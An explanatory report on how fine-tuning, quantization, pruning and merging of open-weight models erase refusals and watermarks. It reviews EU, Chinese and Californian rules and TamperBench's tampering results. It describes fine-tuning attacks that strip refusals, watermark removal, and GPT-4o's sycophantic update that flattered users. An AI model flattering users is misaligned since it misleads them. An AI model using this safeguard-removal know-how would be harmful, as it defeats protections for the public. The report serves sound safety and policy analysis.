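# Safety obligations that later modification of an AI model can erase

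## Where a safeguard sits in a model, and what later changes can do to it

Laws and AI developers' own published policies call for certain safety features in AI models, such as refusing to help build a weapon, putting a hidden mark in generated text, or telling users that they are talking to a machine. A safeguard is any such feature that keeps a model's outputs or behaviour within set limits. While a developer runs the model on its own servers, the safeguards stay where the developer put them. Once the developer publishes the model for download, anyone can change it, and even a change with an innocent purpose, such as making the model small enough for a laptop, can remove a safeguard without any sign. How much of an obligation survives depends on where the safeguard sits and what people do to the model after release.

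### Weights and release

A language model consists of a large set of learned numbers, its weights, and a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. Given some text, the program computes a probability for every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training sets the weights, so almost all of the model's learned behavior depends on them, including its tendency to refuse some requests. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and they fit in a file of about 65 gigabytes.

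Developers differ in how much of a model they release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the options on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, users reach it through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney, or through a programming interface (an API) that lets their own software send requests, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. OpenAI has let customers adapt GPT-5 through such an interface without giving them its weights. The step that matters most for safeguards is releasing the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1, which lets anyone download, run and change the model. A few developers also publish training data and code, and only the most permissive of these releases are strictly open source. Whether a release meets that standard makes little difference to a safeguard,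 because the weights alone are enough to modify the model.

### What people do to a released model

Most modification is ordinary engineering. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) surveys the literature and the trending models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, and groups the modifications it finds into fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging.

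Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. A law firm might do it to get better legal drafting, or a university to support a minority language. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on instead, so people can do it on modest hardware.

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a lower precision so that they take up less memory. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored most of its weights at 4.25 bits each, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. OpenAI did this rounding before release and trained the model's final behaviour with it in place. More often, someone other than the developer quantizes a model after its release. Some methods apply one fixed rounding scheme to any model, while others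 run sample text through the model and choose the rounding that changes its internal calculations least. Neither approach includes a check on whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

Pruning saves memory by removing weights. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or layers, and the model usually needs fine-tuning afterwards to restore performance.

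Merging combines the weights of two or more models, normally from the same family, by some form of averaging, so that one model gains the skills of several. A behaviour that only one of those models had may be weaker after merging. Researchers had tested watermarks only in the simplest case, merging the marked model with its unmarked original. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) adds the more complex cases that occur in practice, with several fine-tuned models and repeated rounds of merging.

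Direct editing is another way to change a model, though it is less a part of routine adaptation. It involves calculating a change to particular weights and applying it without any training. Researchers have used it to correct facts a model has learned, and the same general approach can weaken refusals.

Any of these changes counts as tampering when it weakens a safeguard, on purpose or by accident. So does interfering with the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while running), even though this leaves the weights file unchanged.

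The changes also accumulate. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one modest example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, five were fine-tuned versions and thirteen were quantized ones, and two of the fine-tuned versions had offspring. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which uses Hugging Face download records up to August 2025, describes a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created in the final year of the data, lmstudio-community, a repackager, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Many users therefore get their model from a downstream modifier (anyone who changes a released model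 and then uses or redistributes it), who may be several steps removed from the developer who owed the safeguard.

### Five places a safeguard can sit

| Place | Example | Who can switch it off | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Trained refusals; an in-weights watermark; the habit of telling users it is an AI | Anyone who can change the weights | The weights and some computing power |
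| The code that picks words | A generation-time watermark | Anyone who runs the model themselves | The weights; no training |
| Filters around the model | A classifier that blocks dangerous requests or answers | Whoever operates the service | Control of the software around the model |
| The finished content | Metadata recording that AI made an image | Anyone who handles the file | The file alone |
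| Documents and licences | A usage policy; a model card | Anyone who ignores it or leaves it out when passing the model on | None |

The developer of a closed model controls everything in the first three rows, except what customers can change through a fine-tuning service. The developer of an open-weight model controls none of it after release, and only a safeguard in the weights is sure to reach someone who downloads only the model. Such a safeguard may still be easy to remove, and refusals in particular can be removed with very little further training. A developer can also filter dangerous text out of the training data so that the model never learns the subject. Someone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to supply it, rather than just disable a refusal.

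The difference between the first two rows is easiest to see with watermarks. A model's weights produce a list of probabilities, *p*, for the next word. A generation-time watermark is code that replaces *p* with a slightly altered list, *f*(*p*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key, and picks the word from that. Over a long enough text, the small preferences add up to a pattern that a holder of the key can detect. But Gloaguen and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights has *p* itself and can pick words from it directly. They therefore argue that an open-weight model needs an in-weights watermark, where the developer alters the weights so that *p* already carries the pattern. They use "durability" to mean how well such a mark stays detectable after someone modifies the model. Robustness concerns edits to the text, such as paraphrasing, and a mark can have either property without the other.

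Commercial services rely heavily on filters that screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes this as valuable but adds that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. After an open release, the model therefore has filters only if the next operator chooses to install them. OpenAI acknowledged that businesses deploying gpt-oss may need to build extra safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted products.

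Metadata attached to an image or audio file records where the file came from. People can remove it without access to the model, so this weakness applies equally to closed models. Bengio and colleagues compare metadata to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are useful even though people can tamper with them or wipe them off.

Documents and licences bind people at most, and have no effect on what the model does. On Hugging Face, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* repository holds 196 gigabytes of files, including a usage policy of about 200 bytes, or a couple of lines. Such terms tend to disappear as models are modified and passed on. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models and found that the licence differed in 15% of them, with a marked shift from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone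 who passes the model on to include the agreement. When derivatives of Gemma models switch licence, they most often switch to Apache-2.0 or MIT, which contain no such provisions. The switch may breach the original terms, but a later user who reads only the new licence will not know that.

### Losing a safeguard silently

A safeguard can vanish silently in three different senses, and each defeats a different kind of check.

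A model may lose a safeguard and still work as well as before. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how models stand up to tampering, defines tampering as successful when the model complies with more unsafe requests while its general abilities stay largely intact. The same thing happens without hostile intent. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless fine-tuning raised the rate at which one model, Kimi-Audio, complied with a standard set of harmful requests by 53 percentage points. Its score on a reasoning test fell by about 5 points, and another model's rose slightly, so a buyer who compared only the ability scores would have seen little to worry about.

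An average score can hide many changed answers, even on the questions it is supposed to measure. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports a finding by Dutta and colleagues that quantization flipped between 5% and 13.6% of a model's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while overall accuracy dropped by less than 2%. Accuracy changed so little because the flips mostly cancel out. If seven answers in a hundred go wrong and six others become right, thirteen answers have changed but the score falls by only one point. The experiment measured correctness, not safety, so it does not show that refusals flip at the same rate, but it does show why a stable headline score is poor evidence that behaviour has stayed the same.

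A safeguard can also be lost without anyone being told. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can inspect the training data, intervene during training and repair the model afterwards. Open weights circulate without that oversight, and Hossain and colleagues note that the original provider cannot enforce such defences on them. Later users also get little information. On average, a derived model's card, the page that documents it, is about half as long as its parent's, and Laufer and colleagues found wording typical of automatic generation in about 30% of derivatives. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) starts from a census of roughly 2,700 derivatives of four small models and explains that an organisation that wants to reuse one has to deploy, block or patch it without a full account of how the supplier made it.

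The person modifying a model may not know that the change has weakened its safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies showing that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. Screening the data for harmful content does not help, because these examples contain none. Compression carries a similar risk. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports weaker refusals after quantization and pruning for small devices.

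Hossain and colleagues call this last case accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a benign purpose and erodes its safeguards as a side effect, as opposed to malicious tampering, which is meant to weaken them. A clear warning in the model card, or a short safety test to rerun after fine-tuning, may be enough for a careful developer, but neither will stop someone who wants to remove the safeguard. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removal onerous. But many users have neither the skill nor the motive to try, as Bengio and colleagues observe. A safeguard that survives routine quantization and fine-tuning is therefore worth having even if a determined expert could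 remove it. Anyone drafting a requirement that a safeguard be "resistant to modification" should specify whether it must survive only routine changes or also deliberate attempts to remove it.

### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

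Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when they wrote. They argue that if a comparable fault came to light in gpt-oss, OpenAI could not do what it did for GPT-4o, though they do not allege that it has one. OpenAI acknowledged at release that it would be unable to add further mitigations or revoke access if attackers fine-tuned the model to get past its refusals. It could delete its own page, but Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b* is a complete copy under another company's account, and nobody can count the copies on private machines. It could also publish a corrected version, but users would be free to keep the old one.

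Bengio and colleagues regard removing a model from the big hosting platforms as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to motivated ones. But once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the option of finding a fault in use and then fixing it for everyone. That option mattered in the GPT-4o case, because the company's automated evaluations and its trial with a small group of users had both looked favourable before launch. An open-weight model therefore has to be checked before release. One partial substitute for later fixes is staged release, in which the developer gives access to progressively larger groups and watches for trouble while it still holds the weights.

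### Three kinds of obligation

Because a developer's control ends on the day of release, it matters a great deal what exactly an obligation demands and when.

A result obligation applies to every output, for example by requiring that all text from the model carry a detectable mark or that every conversation include a notice that the user is talking to an AI. The operator of a closed service can continue to meet such an obligation. With open weights, a single modified copy that produces unmarked text means the requirement is no longer met, and the rule must then specify whether the original developer, the modifier or the person running the copy has failed to comply.

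A feature obligation requires a model to have a certain safeguard when the developer releases it, which an inspector can check by examining the released version. Even if the developer complies fully, the most popular derivative may lack the safeguard a week later, so the obligation is only about as useful as the safeguard is resistant to what people ordinarily do to models. If a rule doesn't specify how resistant the safeguard must be, developers can comply with the version that takes the least effort, such as a watermark in the decoding code that the first person to run the model can leave out.

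A process obligation requires a developer to do things such as test the model, document it, keep records and report incidents. Later modification cannot undo a test that has already taken place. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model adversarially to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and the findings remain on record whatever anyone has since done to the weights. But a developer may follow the process faithfully, learn that a safeguard is easy to remove, and release the model anyway, unless the obligation also specifies which findings should stop a release.

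The wording of a rule does not always show whether it imposes a result obligation or a feature obligation. An instruction to "ensure that outputs are marked" reads as a result obligation if it covers copies that other people have altered, and as a feature obligation if it covers only the version the developer published.

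## What the rules require of outputs and behaviour

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives providers an ambiguous instruction to ensure that a system's outputs "are marked in a machine-readable format". The same article requires chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to carry labels. Separate rules, some of them voluntary, cover what a model must refuse to do. China and California have their own disclosure laws. Most of these duties fall on whoever offers a finished product to the public, and only a few account for someone changing the underlying model.

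| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from | Does the text deal with a modified model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (AI Act, Article 50(1)) | Provider of the system | 2 August 2026 | Only by treating some modifiers as new providers |
| Mark generated content (Article 50(2)) | Provider of the system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Only by treating some modifiers as new providers |
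| Label deepfakes and some published text (Article 50(4)) | Professional user | 2 August 2026 | No, but the duty is the same whatever the model |
| Prevent sexual imagery of real people without their consent, and child abuse imagery (Article 5) | Provider and user | 2 December 2026 | Yes, through a test of "significant technical modification" |
| Reduce the most severe risks (Article 55 and the general-purpose code) | Developers of the largest models | 2 August 2025 | Yes, the code names fine-tuning attacks |
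| Label synthetic content (China) | Online services, platforms and users | 1 September 2025 | No |
| Say that a companion chatbot is not human (California) | Operator of the chatbot | 1 January 2026 | No |

### Article 50 binds systems, not bare weights

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. A model becomes part of a system only when someone adds the components people need to use it, such as a chat window.

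Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), open-source systems must comply with Article 50, even though the Act exempts them from many of its other rules. But a developer who publishes only a component, such as a model, has no obligations under the article as long as the component is not itself a system. The Commission encourages, but does not require, model developers to build in transparency measures, partly to help the companies that use their models. A lab that uploads only a model's weights would therefore have no marking duty, but a start-up that packages the same weights as a chat app would.

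The guidelines also partly settle whether the duty extends to altered copies. A provider must keep people informed throughout a system's life, but only for the system as that provider placed it on the market or put it into service. A company that retrains someone else's generative system on new data and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, while the first provider remains responsible for the original. Article 50 therefore imposes a result obligation on each provider for its own version, but not for versions that other companies have changed and renamed.

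This reading is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By November the Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described the guidelines as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

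### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. It has applied since 2 August 2026, with no extra time for older systems. It exempts systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations, and cases where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The European Commission reads "obvious" narrowly, to mean that an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. On this reading, a coding assistant available only to professional developers is exempt, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website is not.

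One prominent notice before the first exchange that the user is dealing with an AI is usually enough. Companion apps, services that give health or financial advice, and systems that deal with children or other vulnerable people will probably also need reminders. A line in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark or a vague word like "assistant" does not meet the requirement. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If a provider cannot foresee when an agent will deal with a person, it must build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

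A provider can handle much of this disclosure with a banner in the interface, separate from the model. But the European Commission says providers must also ensure disclosure whenever a user asks the system about its nature, or seems likely to be confused about whether a human is replying. A fixed banner can't answer a user's question, so the answer has to come from the model, through its training or system prompt, or from extra software that recognises such questions. A company that builds a chatbot on open weights therefore inherits the model's learned reply when someone asks whether it is human. Article 50 makes the company responsible for that reply, even though the developer who trained the model may have no such obligation.

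### Marking what a system generates

Article 50(2) covers systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text. Their providers must mark the output in a form that software can read and make a means of detection available. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, given the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission explains that the state of the art does not necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. A provider could therefore argue that it need not adopt an in-weights watermark until the method has matured.

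Some output needs no mark. The exemptions include spell-checking, translation and other light editing, as well as very short outputs such as single words and image captions. Source code also falls outside the duty, so much of a coding model's output can lawfully go unmarked.

Providers may add the mark during generation, after it, or in the underlying model. They may also rely on a mark supplied by the model's developer, but they must still demonstrate that the result complies. A company is therefore at risk if it downloads a repackaged model and assumes that the original developer's watermark is still there. If quantization or merging has erased the watermark, the company is in breach, and it may not notice because the model can otherwise perform normally.

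The start date was deferred only for the marking requirement, and only for some systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply if their generative systems were on the market before 2 August. A chatbot launched in June 2026 therefore had to identify itself as an AI from August but could leave its text unmarked for another four months. That period has now ended. Providers do not have to mark content that their systems generated before 2 August.

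Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### What the transparency code asks for

The Act does not specify which marks to use. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* fills in the detail. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office, wrote the code, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same name, the code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act. Companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that they do so by comparing their measures with those of a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. The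 code may therefore become the practical benchmark even for companies that have not signed it.

In the code, "will" marks a measure that signatories must carry out, while "encouraged" and "may" mark voluntary ones. Nearly all the measures that concern open weights are voluntary.

The main requirement is two layers of marking on images, audio and video, and on text inside a formatted file such as a PDF. One layer is metadata stating that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, digitally signed so that anyone can detect a later alteration. The other is an imperceptible watermark within the content itself, meant to survive if someone strips the metadata. One layer is enough for some systems built into physical products, such as a car's navigation system, if the output cannot leave the device.

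Plain text that a user can copy and paste cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. The code exempts very short text and requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that detection will be less reliable at this length than in very long documents. Signatories may therefore restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, to avoid giving the public misleading results. A short chatbot reply may carry no mark, and readers may have no direct way to check whether a longer one came from a machine.

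The code's metadata rules drop the duty to keep private signing keys confidential where the setting does not allow it, and give the example of local deployment, where software runs on the user's own device. A company can keep a key secret on its own servers, but if the key comes with a program that people run at home, a determined user can extract it and sign whatever they like. Many people run open-weight models locally. The metadata from these models may still carry a signature, but it will be weaker evidence of where a file came from.

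### How the duty to mark open weights became optional

The first draft of the code, from December 2025, called for developers of open-weight models to encode marks in the weights themselves, which would have made an in-weights watermark a feature obligation. In the final version, Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage model developers to provide watermarking at the model level, so that companies building on the model can comply more easily.

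A developer who follows this encouragement may still not produce a lasting watermark. The code uses "model watermarking" for a watermark that a system adds while generating content. That description fits a generation-time watermark, which users can leave out. A developer could supply one with an open-weight model and do everything the final text suggests without putting any mark in the weights.

The Act itself probably explains the retreat. Article 50 places the marking duty on systems, and the Commission insists that the code cannot extend the Act's obligations, so a compulsory measure for models on their own would have had little legal basis. The loss still matters because the draft measure was the only part of the transparency rules aimed at the weights themselves.

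The rules on removing marks are similarly light. Signatories must prohibit users, in their usage terms or documentation, from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata markings. For systems and models under free and open-source licences, signatories need only tell users in the documentation that leaving the markings alone is best practice. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee compliance downstream. The alert is also easily lost as people modify a model and pass it on. It covers only metadata, and the code contains no instruction to tell users that fine-tuning or quantization might erase a watermark.

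### Robustness covers changes to the content

Measure 3.3 of the code requires marking and detection to keep working after ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as technically feasible. Ordinary alterations include compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning. For deliberate attacks, signatories must assess how well their marks withstand copying, removal, regeneration and modification. These examples all involve changes to the content or its mark, and do not include changes to the model such as fine-tuning, quantization, pruning or merging.

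The measure therefore requires what watermark research calls robustness (surviving changes to the output) but not durability (surviving changes to the model). A watermark that survives paraphrasing but disappears when someone quantizes the model could still comply.

The code's robustness tests are hard to apply to a model that has been modified so that it no longer marks its output. The code measures success by whether a detector still recognises marked content, and this model's content was never marked. A regulator might still argue that the tests must cover such modifications, because signatories must choose the attacks they test according to plausible threats and the context of deployment, and the obvious threat for an open-weight model is that someone will change the weights. An explicit durability requirement would be more reliable than this argument.

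The code also sets no numerical pass mark. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples, including content from other sources, but Bontcheva and colleagues do not define "low". Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own benchmarks before release and regularly afterwards. Two providers could therefore both report compliance with quite different true and false positive rates.

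There is also no dependable fallback once a mark is lost. Forensic detection looks for signs of AI generation in unmarked content, but the code lists it as optional because the available methods were not mature enough to meet the Act's standards. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and could then add model changes to the list of tests.

### Labels on deepfakes and other published content

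Two further paragraphs of Article 50 apply to deployers, meaning anyone who uses AI professionally. Under Article 50(3), deployers who use AI to recognise people's emotions or categorise people from biometric data, such as faces or voices, must tell those people. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Both paragraphs have applied since 2 August 2026, except for some law enforcement uses.

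The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission extends "existing" to things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Deployers must label deepfakes so that people can see or hear the label without any special tool, and the provider's hidden mark does not meet this requirement. An evidently artistic or satirical work may carry a more discreet notice. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

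Modification affects the duty to label deepfakes less than any other part of Article 50. A company that publishes a deepfake must label it whether it used a commercial service, an unmodified open-weight model or a copy with its watermark removed. The duty depends on what the company shows the public, which a regulator can check without examining any weights.

The labelling rule's weakness is a broad exemption for personal use. The Act imposes no obligations on individuals when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, and the Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes and post them on social media. The only mark the Act requires on such an image is the one the provider's system adds. If someone generates the image at home with a model that no longer marks its output, it may reach the public with neither a label nor a watermark, and the person who posted it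 has not broken the labelling rule.

### Refusals and other safeguards against misuse

Article 50 covers honesty about where content comes from and contains nothing about refusing requests. The Act comes closest to requiring refusals in a new Article 5 ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit imagery of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

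A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended for either purpose. It can also break the ban by offering a general-purpose image generator if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct reported misuse. Possible measures listed in the explanatory part of the law include data cleaning, refusal training, content filters and restrictions on use. A deployer also breaks the law by using a system for a prohibited purpose, including by getting round the provider's safeguards.

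Unlike Article 50, the phrase about modification distinguishes changes the original provider must anticipate from changes for which it is not responsible. The provider is clearly responsible for a safeguard that fails when a user rewords a request, but probably not for one that fails only after extensive retraining.

But the law does not define "significant", and most of the difficult cases for open-weight models, such as cheap LoRA fine-tuning or switching off a separate filter, lie in between. If "significant" refers to technical effort, both changes could be minor, and the provider would need safeguards that withstand them. If it refers to how much the model's behaviour changes, both could be significant, and the provider would be responsible for much less. Regulators could remove much of this uncertainty by naming particular changes that safeguards must withstand, or by setting how much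 computing power they must withstand.

The legislators recognised that a provider cannot recall an open release. Providers that keep control of a system through a website or platform could be expected to follow up reports of misuse. For others, the corrective measures must be reasonable given how they released the system, and the text specifically mentions open-source releases. This eases the duty to repair safeguards after release, but providers must still have adequate safeguards when the system first goes on the market.

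### What the largest models must withstand

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and open-source models are not exempt. Unlike Article 50, Article 55 binds the developer of the model itself, so it can apply to someone who publishes only weights.

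The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and separate from the transparency code, describes how developers can comply. Its safety and security chapter focuses on four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Signatories commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure. The code's examples of such pressure include fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). Signatories also commit to taking the release strategy into account. Under that wording, developers of open-weight models would find it hard to defend refusals that work only while the weights remain unchanged.

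The code requires the developer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not specifically require refusals. Training a model to refuse is one option on a list that also includes filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving access in stages, which can mean withholding the weights at first. If no safeguard for a dangerous capability would survive release, it follows that the developer should remove the capability or keep the weights private.

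This makes it the strictest of the EU texts on modification, but it applies only to the largest models and the most severe harms. It does not cover a small open-weight model that stops refusing to write fraudulent emails. Signing is voluntary, although Article 55 binds companies that do not sign. Meta, one of the best-known publishers of open weights, declined to sign when the code appeared. On watermarks and disclosure, the European Commission adds only that safeguards in the model may, where appropriate, form part of a developer's measures under Article 55.

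Developers make comparable promises in their own safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to having safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. In its Frontier AI Framework of the same year, Meta commits to withholding a model it judges high-risk until it has reduced the risk.

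These commitments depend on what a model can do, and they do not guarantee that any particular refusal will last. For example, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially to check whether an attacker could push it up to the High threshold. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below the threshold even then, and released the weights knowing that people could train the refusals away. This is a coherent policy for preventing catastrophe, but it does not assure a business that the downloaded model will keep refusing ordinary harmful requests. A company can also rewrite its own framework, and outsiders have few means of holding it to the earlier version.

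### China's labels and California's chatbot law

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. They require online services to attach explicit labels, which people can see or hear, to content that might mislead the public, such as text from a chatbot that imitates a human writer or speech in a cloned voice. Services must also put an implicit label in the file's metadata that marks the content as synthetic, identifies the service that produced it and gives a reference number. The Measures only encourage watermarks, as the EU does for bare models.

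The Chinese rules rely more on the platforms where content circulates. A platform must check uploaded files for the metadata label and tell viewers when it finds one. If there is no label but the uploader declares the content to be synthetic, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects other traces of AI, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This last category can cover material from a modified model that doesn't mark its output, if the platform's detection works. The EU's Article 50 puts no such duty on platforms that only pass content on, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

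China also prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or from supplying tools to do so. But a service may give a user content without a visible label on request, if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the service keeps records for at least six months. The Measures place labelling duties on services, platforms and users, and do not require a developer who only publishes weights to build a label into them.

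California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that offer human-like conversation and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions, but not ordinary customer-service bots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is artificial. If the operator knows the user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the user of this at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

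Under California's Senate Bill 243, the operator is whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state, which may be a small company running a fine-tuned copy of another developer's open-weight model. The operator can comply with an on-screen notice and a timer, neither of which depends on the weights. The law does not require the model itself to answer truthfully when a user asks whether it is human. A developer who releases weights but operates no chatbot does not have to give notice under the bill. California's AI Transparency Act, which covers marks on generated content, does apply to some of the companies that license or host models.

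## Refusals: how little modification removes them

A developer's promise that an open-weight model will refuse dangerous requests usually depends on training done late in development, after the model has learned most of what it knows, including the dangerous parts. This training changes how the model answers but doesn't remove the knowledge, so a little further training or a direct edit to the weights can make that knowledge available again.

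### How refusal gets into the weights

A language model is trained in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. A model that has only been pretrained, known as a base model, tends to continue whatever text it receives instead of answering it. The second stage, post-training, uses far fewer examples to turn the model into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes it on sample conversations, some of which pair a dangerous request with a refusal. Many developers then use pairs of answers, adjusting the weights to make the better answer in each pair more likely.

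Post-training adjusts a model's weights until a refusal becomes the likely reply to requests like those in the training examples. Nothing in this procedure requires or rewards forgetting. After post-training, a model that has read a great deal of toxicology can still explain how a hospital treats a poisoning, but it declines when someone asks how to poison a neighbour. It has the same knowledge in both cases. Researchers who call refusals shallow mean that a small learned change in behaviour determines whether the model shares what it knows.

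The first clear evidence came in 2023, when Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could suppress a model's refusals and that harmless examples could weaken them too. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported the same year that cheap LoRA fine-tuning was enough to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*

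These early studies covered few models, and each group chose its own tests and training settings, so nobody could tell from them whether a newer model's refusals survived modification better than an older one's.

### How TamperBench compares models

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make that comparison possible. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Sixteen were ordinary models (eight base and eight post-trained), and five were versions other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

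Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering. Six train the model on harmful material in different ways, and two train it on harmless text to imitate an engineer who means no harm. The ninth interferes with the model's activations while it runs.

For each model, Hossain and colleagues tried eight kinds of training with 40 different settings each, 320 runs in total, and kept the most damaging acceptable result for each kind. A single run with badly chosen settings can make a fragile model look robust, and anyone who has the weights can try as often as they like until one attempt succeeds. A ninth method took so much computation that they ran it only once per model, so its results may understate what it can do.

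After each attempt, they measured the model's StrongREJECT score and its general ability. For the StrongREJECT score, another AI model grades whether an answer refuses the harmful request and, if it doesn't, how specific and convincing it is. They tested general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions in subjects from engineering to philosophy. They discarded any attempt that lowered the model's exam score by more than 10% of its original value, so a model that began at 50% had to keep at least 45%.

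### What happened to ordinary models

All 21 models reached a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90, close to full and useful compliance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, still refused about 10% of harmful requests on average after malicious tampering.

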